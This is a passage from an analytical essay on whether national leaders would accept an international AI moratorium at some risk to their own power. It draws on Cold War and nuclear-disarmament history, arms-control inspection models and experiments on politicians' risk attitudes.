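Khrushchev's position was more like that of a government facing an AI catastrophe than any other leader's here. A nuclear war could have killed him and millions of others, and an agreement could remove most of that danger but would humiliate him. In return for his withdrawing the missiles from Cuba, the United States publicly promised not to invade the island and secretly promised to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. The secrecy protected President Kennedy, who would have faced an outcry at home and among his allies over a trade. It also stopped Khrushchev from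 boasting about the withdrawal from Turkey, which was the better of the two concessions he had won.

Khrushchev still boasted to Castro, in a letter on 28 October, that he had settled the crisis "to our advantage". Two days later he told the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný that "we won" because the Americans had promised not to attack Cuba, according to dwkcommentaries' *The Cuban Missile Crisis*.

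Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, and the Cuban missile crisis was part of the case against him. In *The Polyansky Report on Khrushchev's Mistakes in Foreign Policy, October 1964*, Dmitry Polyansky (1964) rejected the claim that Khrushchev's retreat was a victory. But he criticized Khrushchev most harshly for sending the missiles, an act of "adventurism" that he said had brought the world to the brink of nuclear war. Communist officials also told NZPA-Reuter about a 40-page party dossier that listed 29 charges, including errors over Cuba.

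Most of the other charges had nothing to do with Cuba. In November 1964 the Polish leader Władysław Gomułka read his party the reasons Soviet officials had given for removing Khrushchev. The Wilson Center's *Stenographic Protocol of the II Plenary Session of the Central Committee* (1964) describes them as mainly domestic, including Khrushchev's habit of sending his son-in-law abroad on official business. An American government analysis, *Khrushchev's Downfall and Its Consequences, October 1964*, suggested that his attempt to move resources from heavy industry and the military to farming and consumer goods may have triggered his removal.

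The retreat probably made his removal easier but didn't cause it. His colleagues left him in office for two years afterward, and they seem to have blamed him at least as much for starting the crisis as for how he ended it. That distinction might not help a leader who signs an AI agreement after years of promising to win the race, because he could face the same charge of recklessness.

Khrushchev also had some reason to think he would survive losing power. After defeating rivals who tried to oust him in 1957, he gave them minor jobs instead of having them shot, and his own successors later gave him a pension. Suppose he valued such a retirement at 0.6, on a scale where staying in power is 1 and death is 0, and put the chance of a nuclear war that would kill him at 25%. He would then have accepted up to a 63% chance of losing power to prevent the war. If he had expected to be shot, as under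 Stalin, he would have accepted only 25%. These numbers are invented, but his leniency may have made it easier for him to back down.

### Khomeini and the ceasefire of 1988

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. By the middle of 1982 the Iranians had driven out most of the invaders, and Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, Iran's supreme leader, could probably have had peace. He chose instead to invade Iraq, and the war went on for six more years. In July 1988 Iran accepted a United Nations resolution calling for a ceasefire. Khomeini said that accepting it was "more deadly for me than taking poison", according to a translation in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers.

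Khomeini faced losing the war, and the Islamic Republic might not have survived the defeat, but Iran was not facing physical destruction. CounterVortex's *Khomeini letter emerges in Iran nuclear controversy* reports that, shortly before the ceasefire, he wrote to senior officials that the state's finances were "below zero" and that the will to fight was faltering. The military had told him that winning would take 2,500 tanks, 300 warplanes and a substantial number of laser and atomic weapons. Mohsen Rezai, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, had warned him that no victory was in sight for five years, according to *The Khomeini letter*.

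Accepting the ceasefire badly hurt Khomeini's pride. He had promised Iranians that he would fight to the last drop of blood, and he admitted that he was acting only out of "expedience". But he was at little risk of losing power. Nobody in Iran was strong enough to remove him, and the country's political leaders had recommended the ceasefire themselves, as the Associated Press' *'It's Worse Than Poison,' Khomeini Says of Truce* (1988) reported. He was 87, and he died in office the following year.

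Khomeini told the public that he judged the ceasefire to be in the interest of the revolution and its system of government, though he said there were factors he would not discuss for now. He gave up an ideological goal to save the regime, which doesn't show whether he would have given up the regime to save Iranians. The six years after 1982 suggest that he was willing to let Iranians die for that goal as long as the regime looked safe.

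Khomeini seems to have changed his mind because people he trusted gave him bad news, and in this respect Iran in 1988 did better than China in 1959. A CIA review of why its analysts failed to foresee the ceasefire concluded that they should have paid more attention to Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament, who was "willing and able to change the Ayatollah's mind". The reviewers also faulted the analysts for implying that Iranians could endure almost limitless suffering. Outsiders could make the same mistake about AI if they assume that an ideological ruler can't be persuaded.

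The letter warrants some caution because Rafsanjani's office released it in 2006, when his critics were disputing his part in ending the war. He had an interest in publishing a document that put much of the responsibility on the military's assessment.

### Mao and Putin on nuclear war

Other rulers have talked about the destruction of humanity more calmly than these leaders acted when it was close. In November 1957 Mao told a conference of Communist parties in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill half of mankind, but the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone and the whole world would become socialist. His comments shocked the Kremlin, according to *Mao, Khrushchev, and the Moscow Conference, 1957*.

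If Mao meant what he said, he would have accepted more than a billion deaths for the sake of a political victory. But he predicted that his side would survive, so even taken literally, his words don't show that he would have accepted extinction. He also had reasons to say this without meaning it. China had no nuclear weapons in 1957, so sounding unafraid was one of the few ways he could discourage a nuclear attack, and he wanted to persuade the Soviet leaders to stand up to the Americans.

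Mao talked about losing half of mankind in a nuclear war, but China's nuclear policy under him was much more careful than that. When China tested its first bomb in October 1964, it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. It then kept a small arsenal for decades, apparently with the warheads stored apart from the missiles. Mao did take serious risks with conventional force. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island, and later that year Moscow hinted that it might attack China's nuclear sites. Mao's government then agreed to border talks, and in October most of the leadership, including Mao, left Beijing for fear of a surprise attack.

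Vladimir Putin made a similarly alarming remark in a film released in March 2018. "Why would we want a world where there's no Russia?" he asked, as translated in Meduza's *Contrary to public opinion, President Putin is not in favor of nuclear* (2018). In the same interview, he said that Russia would launch its missiles only if its warning system detected an attack on Russian territory. In context, then, he was describing revenge for a country already doomed rather than threatening to end the world to avoid defeat, and he wouldn't be sacrificing Russia to keep his office. Bershidsky (2018), in *Putin Is Living in a World Without Rules*, compared Putin's language that October to a suicide bomber's, but also reported that Putin had rejected a pre-emptive strike.

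The remark is more worrying if Putin doesn't separate Russia from himself. In 2014 Vyacheslav Volodin, then a senior Kremlin official, said that without Putin there was no Russia. A ruler who believed this about himself would see a coup as the end of his nation, so he would not see a choice between losing power and losing his country.

So far his conduct has been more restrained than his threats. In the full-scale war he began against Ukraine in 2022, he did not use nuclear weapons when Russian forces abandoned the city of Kherson, or when Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Meduza's *They wanted to provoke us* (2025) reports that in May 2025 he accused the West of trying to provoke him by letting Ukraine fire Western missiles into Russia, but said he had seen no need for a nuclear response. None of these setbacks came close to removing him from power, so they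 don't show what he would do if one did.

Both men had reasons to sound more reckless than they were, since a nuclear threat works only if others believe it. Their words are therefore weak evidence that either would accept the destruction of his country. Similarly, a leader's declaration that his nation will win the AI race at any cost is weak evidence that he would accept its destruction.

### A filtered sample

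No leader has destroyed the world, but we couldn't be studying the record if one had. Suppose leaders had a one in five chance of choosing disaster in each world-threatening crisis. The world would have only a 33% chance of surviving five such crises, but if it did, historians would find that leaders had backed down every time. Survivors would therefore see a perfect record whether their leaders had been wise or everyone had just been lucky.

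This filter doesn't exclude cases in which a single country was ruined, because people elsewhere survive to record them. But there are few such cases, and they differ too much for a count to be useful. Hirohito and Khomeini ended wars partly to save their regimes. They might have chosen differently if saving the country had meant certainly losing the regime.

Francisco Solano López, the dictator of Paraguay, fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay in the 1860s. The three allies had pledged to overthrow his government. López met the Argentine president in 1866 to discuss peace, but he wouldn't give up power, and he fought on until Brazilian soldiers killed him in 1870. Estimates of the share of Paraguayans who died range from less than a fifth to about two-thirds. López had other reasons to resist, since the allies also planned to take much of Paraguay's territory, and he may have believed until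 late in the war that he could win better terms. But he kept fighting long after the scale of the losses must have been obvious.

López is the best candidate for a ruler who knowingly let his nation be destroyed rather than give up power, but even his case is doubtful. Hitler apparently wanted Germany ruined, but only once his rule was already doomed. Castro was willing to see Cuba destroyed, but he didn't think backing down would save it. Khrushchev had a clearer choice than either of them and backed down, in a system where a leader who lost power could hope to retire on a pension.

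## Governments asked to admit inspectors or give up weapons

Arms control offers are more like an AI agreement than lost wars are. One government asks another to admit inspectors or give up a capability, and both are supposed to end up safer. Governments have received many such offers since 1945, and their responses help show which parts of a bargain leaders find most dangerous.

### The Baruch Plan

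In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, set out the terms in a speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, control uranium supplies, and license and inspect less dangerous activities. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. The five great powers could normally veto any punishment by the United Nations, but Baruch wanted no veto over punishments for breaking these rules.

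The order of the steps was a serious obstacle. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union would have had to start opening its mines and laboratories while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb. Baruch argued that a country needs "more than words to reassure it" before it gives up a winning weapon. He was explaining the American position, but Stalin could have said the same about giving up the chance to build one. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not make its own.

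Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every country would first ban the bomb and only then discuss how to check compliance, according to OSTI, an American government archive. The great powers would keep their veto. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

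Stalin's cables show that the Soviet side moved slightly in those six months, although *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American bomb programme, says neither side budged. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and on 9 November he approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent inspection bodies. These would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

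In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway discusses the cables and doubts that Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. If Holloway is right, Stalin risked little by accepting inspection on paper. There is much stronger evidence that Stalin was determined to end the American monopoly. He ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

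Stalin also had reasons to fear real inspection. Foreign inspectors who traced the uranium to its source would have found prison labour and much else that he kept secret from his own people. But the cables don't show how much this influenced him, and he may never have needed to consider it, since he had already decided to build the bomb.

Stalin's refusal is weak evidence that he would have risked destruction to keep his power. The Americans had only a handful of bombs in 1946, and he probably thought it more dangerous to leave them with a monopoly than to build his own. Truman gave up nothing either, although he faced no risk of a coup.

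### What had changed by 1987

Forty-one years after Baruch's speech, Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which let American inspectors into Soviet missile sites and banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

Soviet generals began losing faith in nuclear war well before Gorbachev took office. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace the change to staff studies of 1968 and 1972. Soviet war plans called for advances of 150 kilometres a day, but the studies found that troops on a nuclear battlefield couldn't advance even 50 and that most of them would die of radiation poisoning. The military still assumed victory in its official exercises because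 Party doctrine required it.

Gorbachev was also much less afraid of attack than his predecessors. In January 1986 his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that the risk Gorbachev was taking wasn't a real one, "because no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". Chernyaev added that the country couldn't revive until it was free of the arms race. By early 1987, Gorbachev had stopped worrying that the American missile defence programme would lead to a first strike from space, partly because Soviet scientists told him it wouldn't work.

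Accounts differ about who first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Savranskaya and Blanton credit the Soviets, in late March 1987. The National Security Archive describes a proposal from that month that the Soviets accepted, to the Americans' surprise. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, trace the idea to an American proposal in the first round of talks between 1980 and 1983, and say that American officials later decided they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. All three accounts agree that the Soviet position changed dramatically. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections because neither side wanted the other's inspectors in every weapons factory.

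One difficulty for negotiators was that a Soviet factory made both a banned missile and a permitted one that looked similar. The Americans solved this with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the details of the permitted one. Coe and Vaynman also report that Soviet political leaders suspected their military opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. If the leaders were right, inspections would embarrass the generals without making the country easier to attack.

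Gorbachev took a political risk. In April 1987 he agreed to include the Oka, a new missile, in the treaty, even though the Soviet side said its range was only 400 kilometres, too short for the treaty to cover. He kept Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, out of the room while he made the concession, and didn't announce it to the Politburo until July. The defence minister, Sergey Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". That May, a West German teenager flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace Sokolov with the more loyal Dmitry Yazov.

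Four years later Yazov, whom Gorbachev had promoted for his loyalty, joined the coup against him. The plotters mainly wanted to stop a new treaty that would have given much of Moscow's power to the Soviet republics, so it would be wrong to blame the coup on the INF Treaty, though they also had several years of concessions to resent. Gorbachev probably didn't see the INF Treaty as a threat to his office. He thought it would help him save the Soviet system by making it cheaper to defend, so he is a poor example of a leader who knowingly traded power for safety.

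He is a better example of how a change of leader can change the answer. Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as New Books Network summarises it, argues that uncertainty caused by leadership transitions or unrest can make arms control possible. If so, the best time to propose an AI agreement might be soon after a new leader takes over, even if the previous one refused.

### When inspection makes a government less safe

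Coe and Vaynman ask why governments so often refuse to let rivals check whether they are arming. Arms races are expensive, and two governments that both stopped arming could keep the same balance of power and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would cheat, but a government could prove it wasn't cheating by letting the other side look.

Their model has one government that might build a weapon and another that wants to stop it. In each period a secret programme has a chance λ of producing the weapon, and if it doesn't, inspectors or spies have a chance τ of detecting it. S is how much better off the two sides are together with a deal than without one, which is the most that could be offered as a reward for complying. G is what the first government gains by getting the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying.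 If we ignore the discount on later payoffs, there can be a deal that the government won't secretly break when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. It includes λ because a finished weapon soon becomes obvious. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating.

Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2 (these numbers are invented). If a secret programme has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the detection rate must be at least 33%. If the chance is 20%, the rate must be at least about 88%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum rate the *transparency requirement*, and it rises steeply with how quickly a cheat could finish.

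Their second condition, the *security requirement*, protects the government that admits inspectors. Inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting government would do better to attack than to keep the deal. Inspectors looking for a forbidden weapon may also learn where the air defences are, or which colonels are unhappy. For example, if keeping the deal is worth at most 60 to the inspecting government, and the value of attacking rises steadily from 40 if inspections reveal nothing to 70 if they catch every violation, then that government would do better to use what it had learned and attack once inspections catch more than about 67% of violations.

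With the slower programme, any detection rate between 33% and 67% satisfies both conditions, so a deal is possible. With the faster one, inspectors would need a rate of 88% to prevent cheating, but anything above 67% would invite attack. No deal can work, even though both governments would prefer one to an arms race. (This simplifies the full model, in which better prospects in an attack also reduce S.)

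In the model, governments could always reach a deal if inspections revealed cheating and nothing else, however strong the temptation to cheat. Distrust alone can't prevent an agreement, because good enough inspections remove the need for trust. The obstacle is that the inspecting government can't commit to not exploiting anything else it learns.

The history that Coe and Vaynman collect fits this fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the dockyards. They never agreed to limit armies or air forces, because that would have required inspectors. Britain was afraid that inspectors would discover how few weapons it had. Its First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. During the Cold War, the superpowers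 limited missile launchers, which they could see by satellite.

Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics matters less than it seems to. They argue that hawks oppose treaties largely because the inspections are too weak, and that the inspections are weak because stronger ones would be dangerous. This may be true of Washington, but it doesn't cover a leader who fears he will lose his job over a treaty that makes his country safer. The model treats each government as having one set of interests, but in the case that supports it best, inspection threatened the leader much more than his country.

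### Iraq before 2003

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and admit inspectors. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, though it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons Iraq did not have.

Coe and Vaynman draw on research by Gregory Koblentz to explain why. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein throughout these years. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons programme, but he also lived in them. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which had run the concealment of the weapons but also protected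 him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as proof of guilt. They had some reason to, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. But their conclusion did serious harm, and it shows how little one can tell about a leader's motives from a refusal.

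Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. It is doubtful that the war would have been avoided. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and let them into a presidential palace within days. They found no stockpiles, and the United States still invaded four months after they returned. By then Washington wanted Saddam gone, and it isn't clear that any amount of openness would have saved him.

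Saddam seems to have considered the risks to himself but judged them badly. Inspectors might have helped somebody kill him, while obstructing them risked an invasion that he apparently thought unlikely until very late. He lost power, and in 2006 an Iraqi court had him hanged.

### South Africa's two decisions

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six finished bombs and parts for a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He closed the programme and had the bombs dismantled, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. In the same years he released Nelson Mandela and negotiated the end of white rule, and as a result lost the presidency in the election of April 1994.

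The timing suggests that the government did not give up its weapons and its power in a single bargain for peace. De Klerk decided to end the programme within months of taking office, before serious talks with Mandela's African National Congress (ANC) had begun. He also kept the bombs secret until March 1993, when they no longer existed, so he could not have traded their dismantling for anything from the ANC.

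The bombs had also lost most of their purpose. South Africa had built them with a Soviet-backed attack in mind, while Cuban troops were fighting in Angola. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw, and the Cold War was ending. The government's most dangerous opponents were now its own citizens, and it couldn't use nuclear weapons against them. Keeping the bombs would have prolonged the country's isolation for very little benefit.

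Many people have suspected that the white government also wanted to keep the ANC from inheriting the bomb. De Klerk denied this. If it's true, the two decisions were connected, but he still didn't trade power for disarmament. He would have disarmed because he expected to lose power, and disarming didn't make that loss more likely.

De Klerk's decision about power is the more useful one for judging exit values. He first tried to get a lasting veto for the white minority, but failed. He then settled for a five-year power-sharing government, protection for civil servants' jobs and pensions, and the prospect of amnesty for political crimes. He served as Mandela's deputy until 1996 and died at home in 2021. Guarantees like these made electoral defeat bearable for him and his supporters, and the ANC had a reason to honour them because it needed the army and the civil service to cooperate.

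### Libya gives up its programme

Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969, announced in December 2003 that he would abandon his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Secret talks with Britain and the United States had begun that March, as the invasion of Iraq approached. In October investigators had seized a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, so he knew that his suppliers were exposed. In January 2004 American planes took the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee. Western governments lifted sanctions and resumed diplomatic relations, and oil companies returned.

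In February 2011 Libyans rose up against Muammar Gaddafi. In March the United Nations Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO bombed his army for seven months. On 20 October an air strike hit his convoy as he fled his home town, and rebels caught and killed him.

Gaddafi gave up less than people usually suppose. Much of his centrifuge equipment was still in boxes, and Libya was probably years from a bomb, if it could have built one at all. In exchange, he got more than seven years of trade and respectability. Western governments hadn't promised to protect him from his own people. A nuclear weapon would also have been little use against rebels in Benghazi.

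The weapons programme Gaddafi gave up in 2003 might still have kept NATO out. Governments that had welcomed him back helped to overthrow him once he was weak and unpopular. Whether this technically broke a promise didn't matter much to other dictators, who could see that the goodwill he had gained by disarming did not protect him.

### North Korea refuses

North Korea drew this conclusion immediately. In March 2011, as the bombing began, its foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament an invasion tactic. In January 2016 its state news agency said Saddam and Gaddafi had both been destroyed after giving up their nuclear programmes. North Korean officials were furious in 2018 when Bolton, then national security adviser, recommended the "Libya model" for their country.

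North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, five years before Gaddafi was killed, so Libya can't be why it wanted one. It had resisted inspectors for even longer. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) see two suspected waste sites, and talks in 2008 broke down over how to verify its declarations. A closed police state would find inspections hard to accept whatever happened to Gaddafi. His death gave North Korea's leaders a better argument for a policy they already had, and perhaps made it harder for anyone in Pyongyang to argue against it.

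In September 2022 North Korea passed a law that allows it to use nuclear weapons if an attack on its leadership has begun or appears imminent. The law requires a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy endangers the system that commands the country's nuclear forces. It thus ties the survival of many other people, including North Koreans, to Kim Jong Un's. If he died in an attack and his officers obeyed the law, American retaliation would probably destroy the country.

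This looks like Kim putting his own life ahead of his nation's. He could also be trying to deter an attack altogether, and might think that this protects everyone. Either way, he accepts some risk of national destruction to reduce the risk to himself. In September 2025 he said he would never give up his weapons but could talk to the United States if it stopped asking him to disarm. He might accept limits that left his deterrent in place.

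### Iran between the two

Iran tried a middle course by developing the ability to produce a bomb without building one. In 2015 it agreed to strict limits and close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Coe and Vaynman point out that the agreement allowed comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They think this was sensible, because inspectors on the bases might have gathered information for a later attack, and Iran would have refused.

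The United States left the agreement in 2018, under a new president, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within its main limits. Iran gradually broke the limits from 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several senior Iranian commanders and scientists. The United States then bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a complex at Isfahan, all of which the IAEA had been inspecting. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency, which lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In February 2026, while negotiations continued, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

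Iranian officials accused the inspectors of helping Iran's enemies. There is little public evidence for this, and Western intelligence agencies knew about Natanz and Fordow before inspectors went there. But even without proof, a ruler may hesitate to open his most important facilities when he can see that inspected sites were bombed and that the leader who approved the 2015 agreement is dead.

Rulers could conclude from this that Iran should have built a bomb quickly, as North Korea did. They could also conclude that Iran should have stayed further away from having one, because it was bombed for enriching uranium. The first conclusion will probably appeal more to a ruler who already distrusts the United States.

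### Promises that nobody can guarantee

These cases share a difficulty that political scientists call a *commitment problem*. Two sides could both gain from a bargain, but one of them will later have a reason to break it, and both know this in advance. If giving up a weapon weakens a ruler, his enemies may be tempted to demand more from him afterwards. Even if they are sincere when they sign, their successors may abandon the agreement, as President Trump did in 2018 when he withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal that his predecessor had made with Iran.

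In the one-leader model, even a small doubt about foreign governments can make a ruler refuse to sign. As before, a ruler who cares only about power should accept a 3% chance of a coup to remove a 10% danger from AI. Now suppose that signing also weakens him, so that each year there is a 1% chance that a foreign government will remove him. Over seven years, his chance of keeping power is 0.97 × 0.99⁷, or just over 90%, which is slightly better than the 90% he gets by refusing. Over eight years it falls below 90%, and he should refuse. A ruler in his forties who hopes to govern for decades would need a far more reliable promise that foreign governments will leave him in power.

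The leader could believe in the danger, want the protection and have no objection to the agreement itself, but still turn it down because nobody can guarantee how other governments will treat him in ten years. Better evidence about AI would help only by raising the 10%.

Governments have found partial solutions. The INF Treaty made the United States and the Soviet Union destroy missiles, but each kept thousands of other nuclear weapons for its defense. South Africa's white leaders got guarantees from people who still needed their help. Disarming in stages can also help because each side can stop if the other cheats, although the Baruch Plan failed partly because the two countries could not agree on who would go first. Written assurances alone have a poor record. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for a promise from Russia, Britain and the United States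 to respect its borders, and Russia broke the promise twenty years later.

### How AI differs from the bomb

A government that builds superintelligence might lose control of it and be among the first victims. This gives its leader a reason to stop that Gaddafi and Kim did not have with their nuclear programs. Gaddafi's centrifuges endangered him only because foreigners objected to them. Suppose a ruler puts the danger of catastrophe at 10% and attributes 4 percentage points of that to his own country's project. If he had the exit value of 0.40 estimated earlier for a dictator facing a coup, he would accept about a 7% chance of losing power to stop that project, whatever other countries did. This assumes that a rival's project wouldn't replace it as a source of danger.

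The commitment problem should also be milder for the United States and China, the governments that matter most. Both would keep their nuclear weapons under an AI moratorium, so neither would be exposed as Libya was. The draft by the MIRI researchers also requires both to stop at the same time. A ruler who relied on AI to control his own population would have more to fear, because an agreement could weaken him at home even if he kept his missiles.

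Inspection could be harder for AI, however. Enriching uranium takes large plants and a lot of time, while a bomb's design is easier to conceal. Similarly, big data centres are hard to hide, but a better training method can fit on a laptop. If a secret project needed only a few chips, governments would have to reveal much more to show that they were complying. The same data centres may also serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies, so inspectors would be close to secrets unrelated to superintelligence. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of governments that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. This was less of a problem for medium-range missiles, which had little civilian use. A sensor like the one at the Soviet missile factory would ease the problem considerably if it could confirm that a cluster of chips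 was not training a forbidden system and reveal nothing else about what the chips were doing.

All of this depends on whether the ruler believes AI could escape his control. If he doesn't, he will see superintelligence as a more powerful weapon, and Gaddafi's overthrow after giving up his nuclear weapons program as a good reason to keep it.

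## Surveys, experiments and simulated crises

No leader has yet had to choose between staying in office and preventing an AI catastrophe, but researchers have given politicians, students and former officials choices that resemble it. Unlike historical cases, these studies give everyone the same choice, which makes the responses easier to compare. They are less realistic because nobody loses power or dies by choosing badly.

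### What loss aversion predicts

The one-leader model assumes that leaders weigh each outcome by its value and its likelihood. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people tend to depart from this. Booij, van Praag and van de Kuilen explain that, in this theory, people judge outcomes as changes from a *reference point*, such as what they have now, rather than by how much they end up with. *Loss aversion* is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that losses count a little more than twice as much as gains.

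A ruler who measures losses from his present power would accept the same risk of losing it (q*) to prevent a catastrophe, with or without loss aversion. A coup and a catastrophe are both losses to him, so doubling the weight of losses makes signing an agreement and refusing one look worse by the same factor.

Loss aversion does make the prize for winning less tempting. The earlier ruler with an exit value of 0, who put the danger at 10% and valued permanent rule at 1.05, had a q* of 5.5%. If losses count double, his q* rises to about 7.8%, because the extra 0.05 is a gain and now counts for less relative to the chance of death.

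The prediction changes if an agreement brings a certain loss. Suppose a leader would definitely lose a tenth of what he has by signing, but would have a 10% chance of losing everything by racing. The expected losses are equal. In prospect theory, though, each further loss hurts a little less than the one before, so losing everything feels less than ten times as bad as losing a tenth. On the 1992 estimates, the certain loss feels about 30% worse than the gamble, so the leader would be expected to race.

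However, people also tend to give small probabilities too much weight. On the same estimates, a 10% chance of a loss counts as about 17%, which is enough to make him sign after all. We therefore can't tell what the theory predicts until we know how leaders weigh small chances.

A leader's response also depends on what he regards as already his. In *Political Parties' Strategies, Losses and Shifting Reference Points*, Schumacher, van der Velden and Vis describe a party's reference point as its internal standard of performance, which can differ from its current position. An American president who thinks the lead in AI belongs to his country would see a moratorium as a certain loss. A Chinese leader who thinks his country is behind might see the same moratorium as a gain, unless he already expects China to overtake the United States.

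### Politicians in experiments

In one of Kahneman and Tversky's best-known experiments, participants choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 people. One would certainly save 200 of them, while the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths, so they are told that 400 people will certainly die under the safe programme. Most people choose the safe programme in the first version and the gamble in the second, although the outcomes are the same in both.

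In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave a test of this kind to 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. In a second round, they gave more than 370 members other choices. They also gave the same tests to samples of ordinary citizens. The results below come from *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

| Choice | Politicians | Citizens |
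|---|---|---|
| Gambled when the options described lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Gambled when the options described deaths | 80% | 71% |
| Voted to extend a loan programme that had lost money | 84% | 71% |
| Kept the economic plan described as existing policy | 67% | 64% |

Changing the wording nearly doubled the share of politicians who gambled. If leaders react the same way to AI, their advisers could make them more willing to race by describing a moratorium as giving up a lead, and less willing by describing it as a way to keep what they have.

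The loan question is harder to interpret. A government had put $500 million into loans for small businesses and got less back than it expected, and officials wanted another $100 million. Sheffer and colleagues take the politicians' willingness to approve the money as a sign that they persist with failing policies because of what they have already spent. That would be worrying in a government that had spent hundreds of billions on AI. But the officials in the question also forecast that the extra money would recover the whole loss, so a politician who believed them had a good reason to vote yes. Politicians were also no more willing to continue after a loss of $200 million (81%) than after one of $50 million (86%). The last result in the table shows little, because the difference between politicians and citizens is within the margin of error.

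Some of the politicians read that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking how they would vote on the loans. This lowered support for the extension from 86% to 81%, a change that could be due to chance. The politicians also said how large a budget would persuade them to wait two years for a community centre when they could have a $10 million one in six months. An approaching election raised the average answer only from $14.0 million to about $14.7 million, which was also not statistically significant, and politicians with insecure seats did not react more strongly than those with safe ones. These questions come closest to putting the politicians' own jobs at stake, but an imaginary election is a very mild threat.

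Studies disagree about whether politicians are fonder of risk than other people. Heß, von Scheve and colleagues (2013), in *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population*, surveyed German legislators in 2011 and found them much fonder of risk than the average person, and even than the self-employed. An experiment in *How politicians make decisions under risk* found that politicians gambled less than students when facing losses, the opposite of the pattern in the disease test. The choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement, since students also differ from the general public.

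Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, tested Dutch members of parliament and found that, like other people, they changed their attitude to risk when outcomes became losses. A later review, Vis and Stolwijk's *In ‘A League of Their Own?’*, reports that the legislators were less prone than students to overweight very small chances. If that is true of heads of government, it removes the part of prospect theory that favoured signing in the earlier example. A leader who treats a 10% danger as 10%, but still hates a certain loss, would race. Linde and Vis also found that the legislators judged gains and losses more by votes than by policy, which fits the idea that politicians think about office first.

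Bahamonde and Canales (2022) used an economic experiment to argue that parties buy more votes when they are winning, because they have something to lose, and also after heavy losses. Similarly, secure and failing rulers might both give up a lot to stay in office, though for different reasons.

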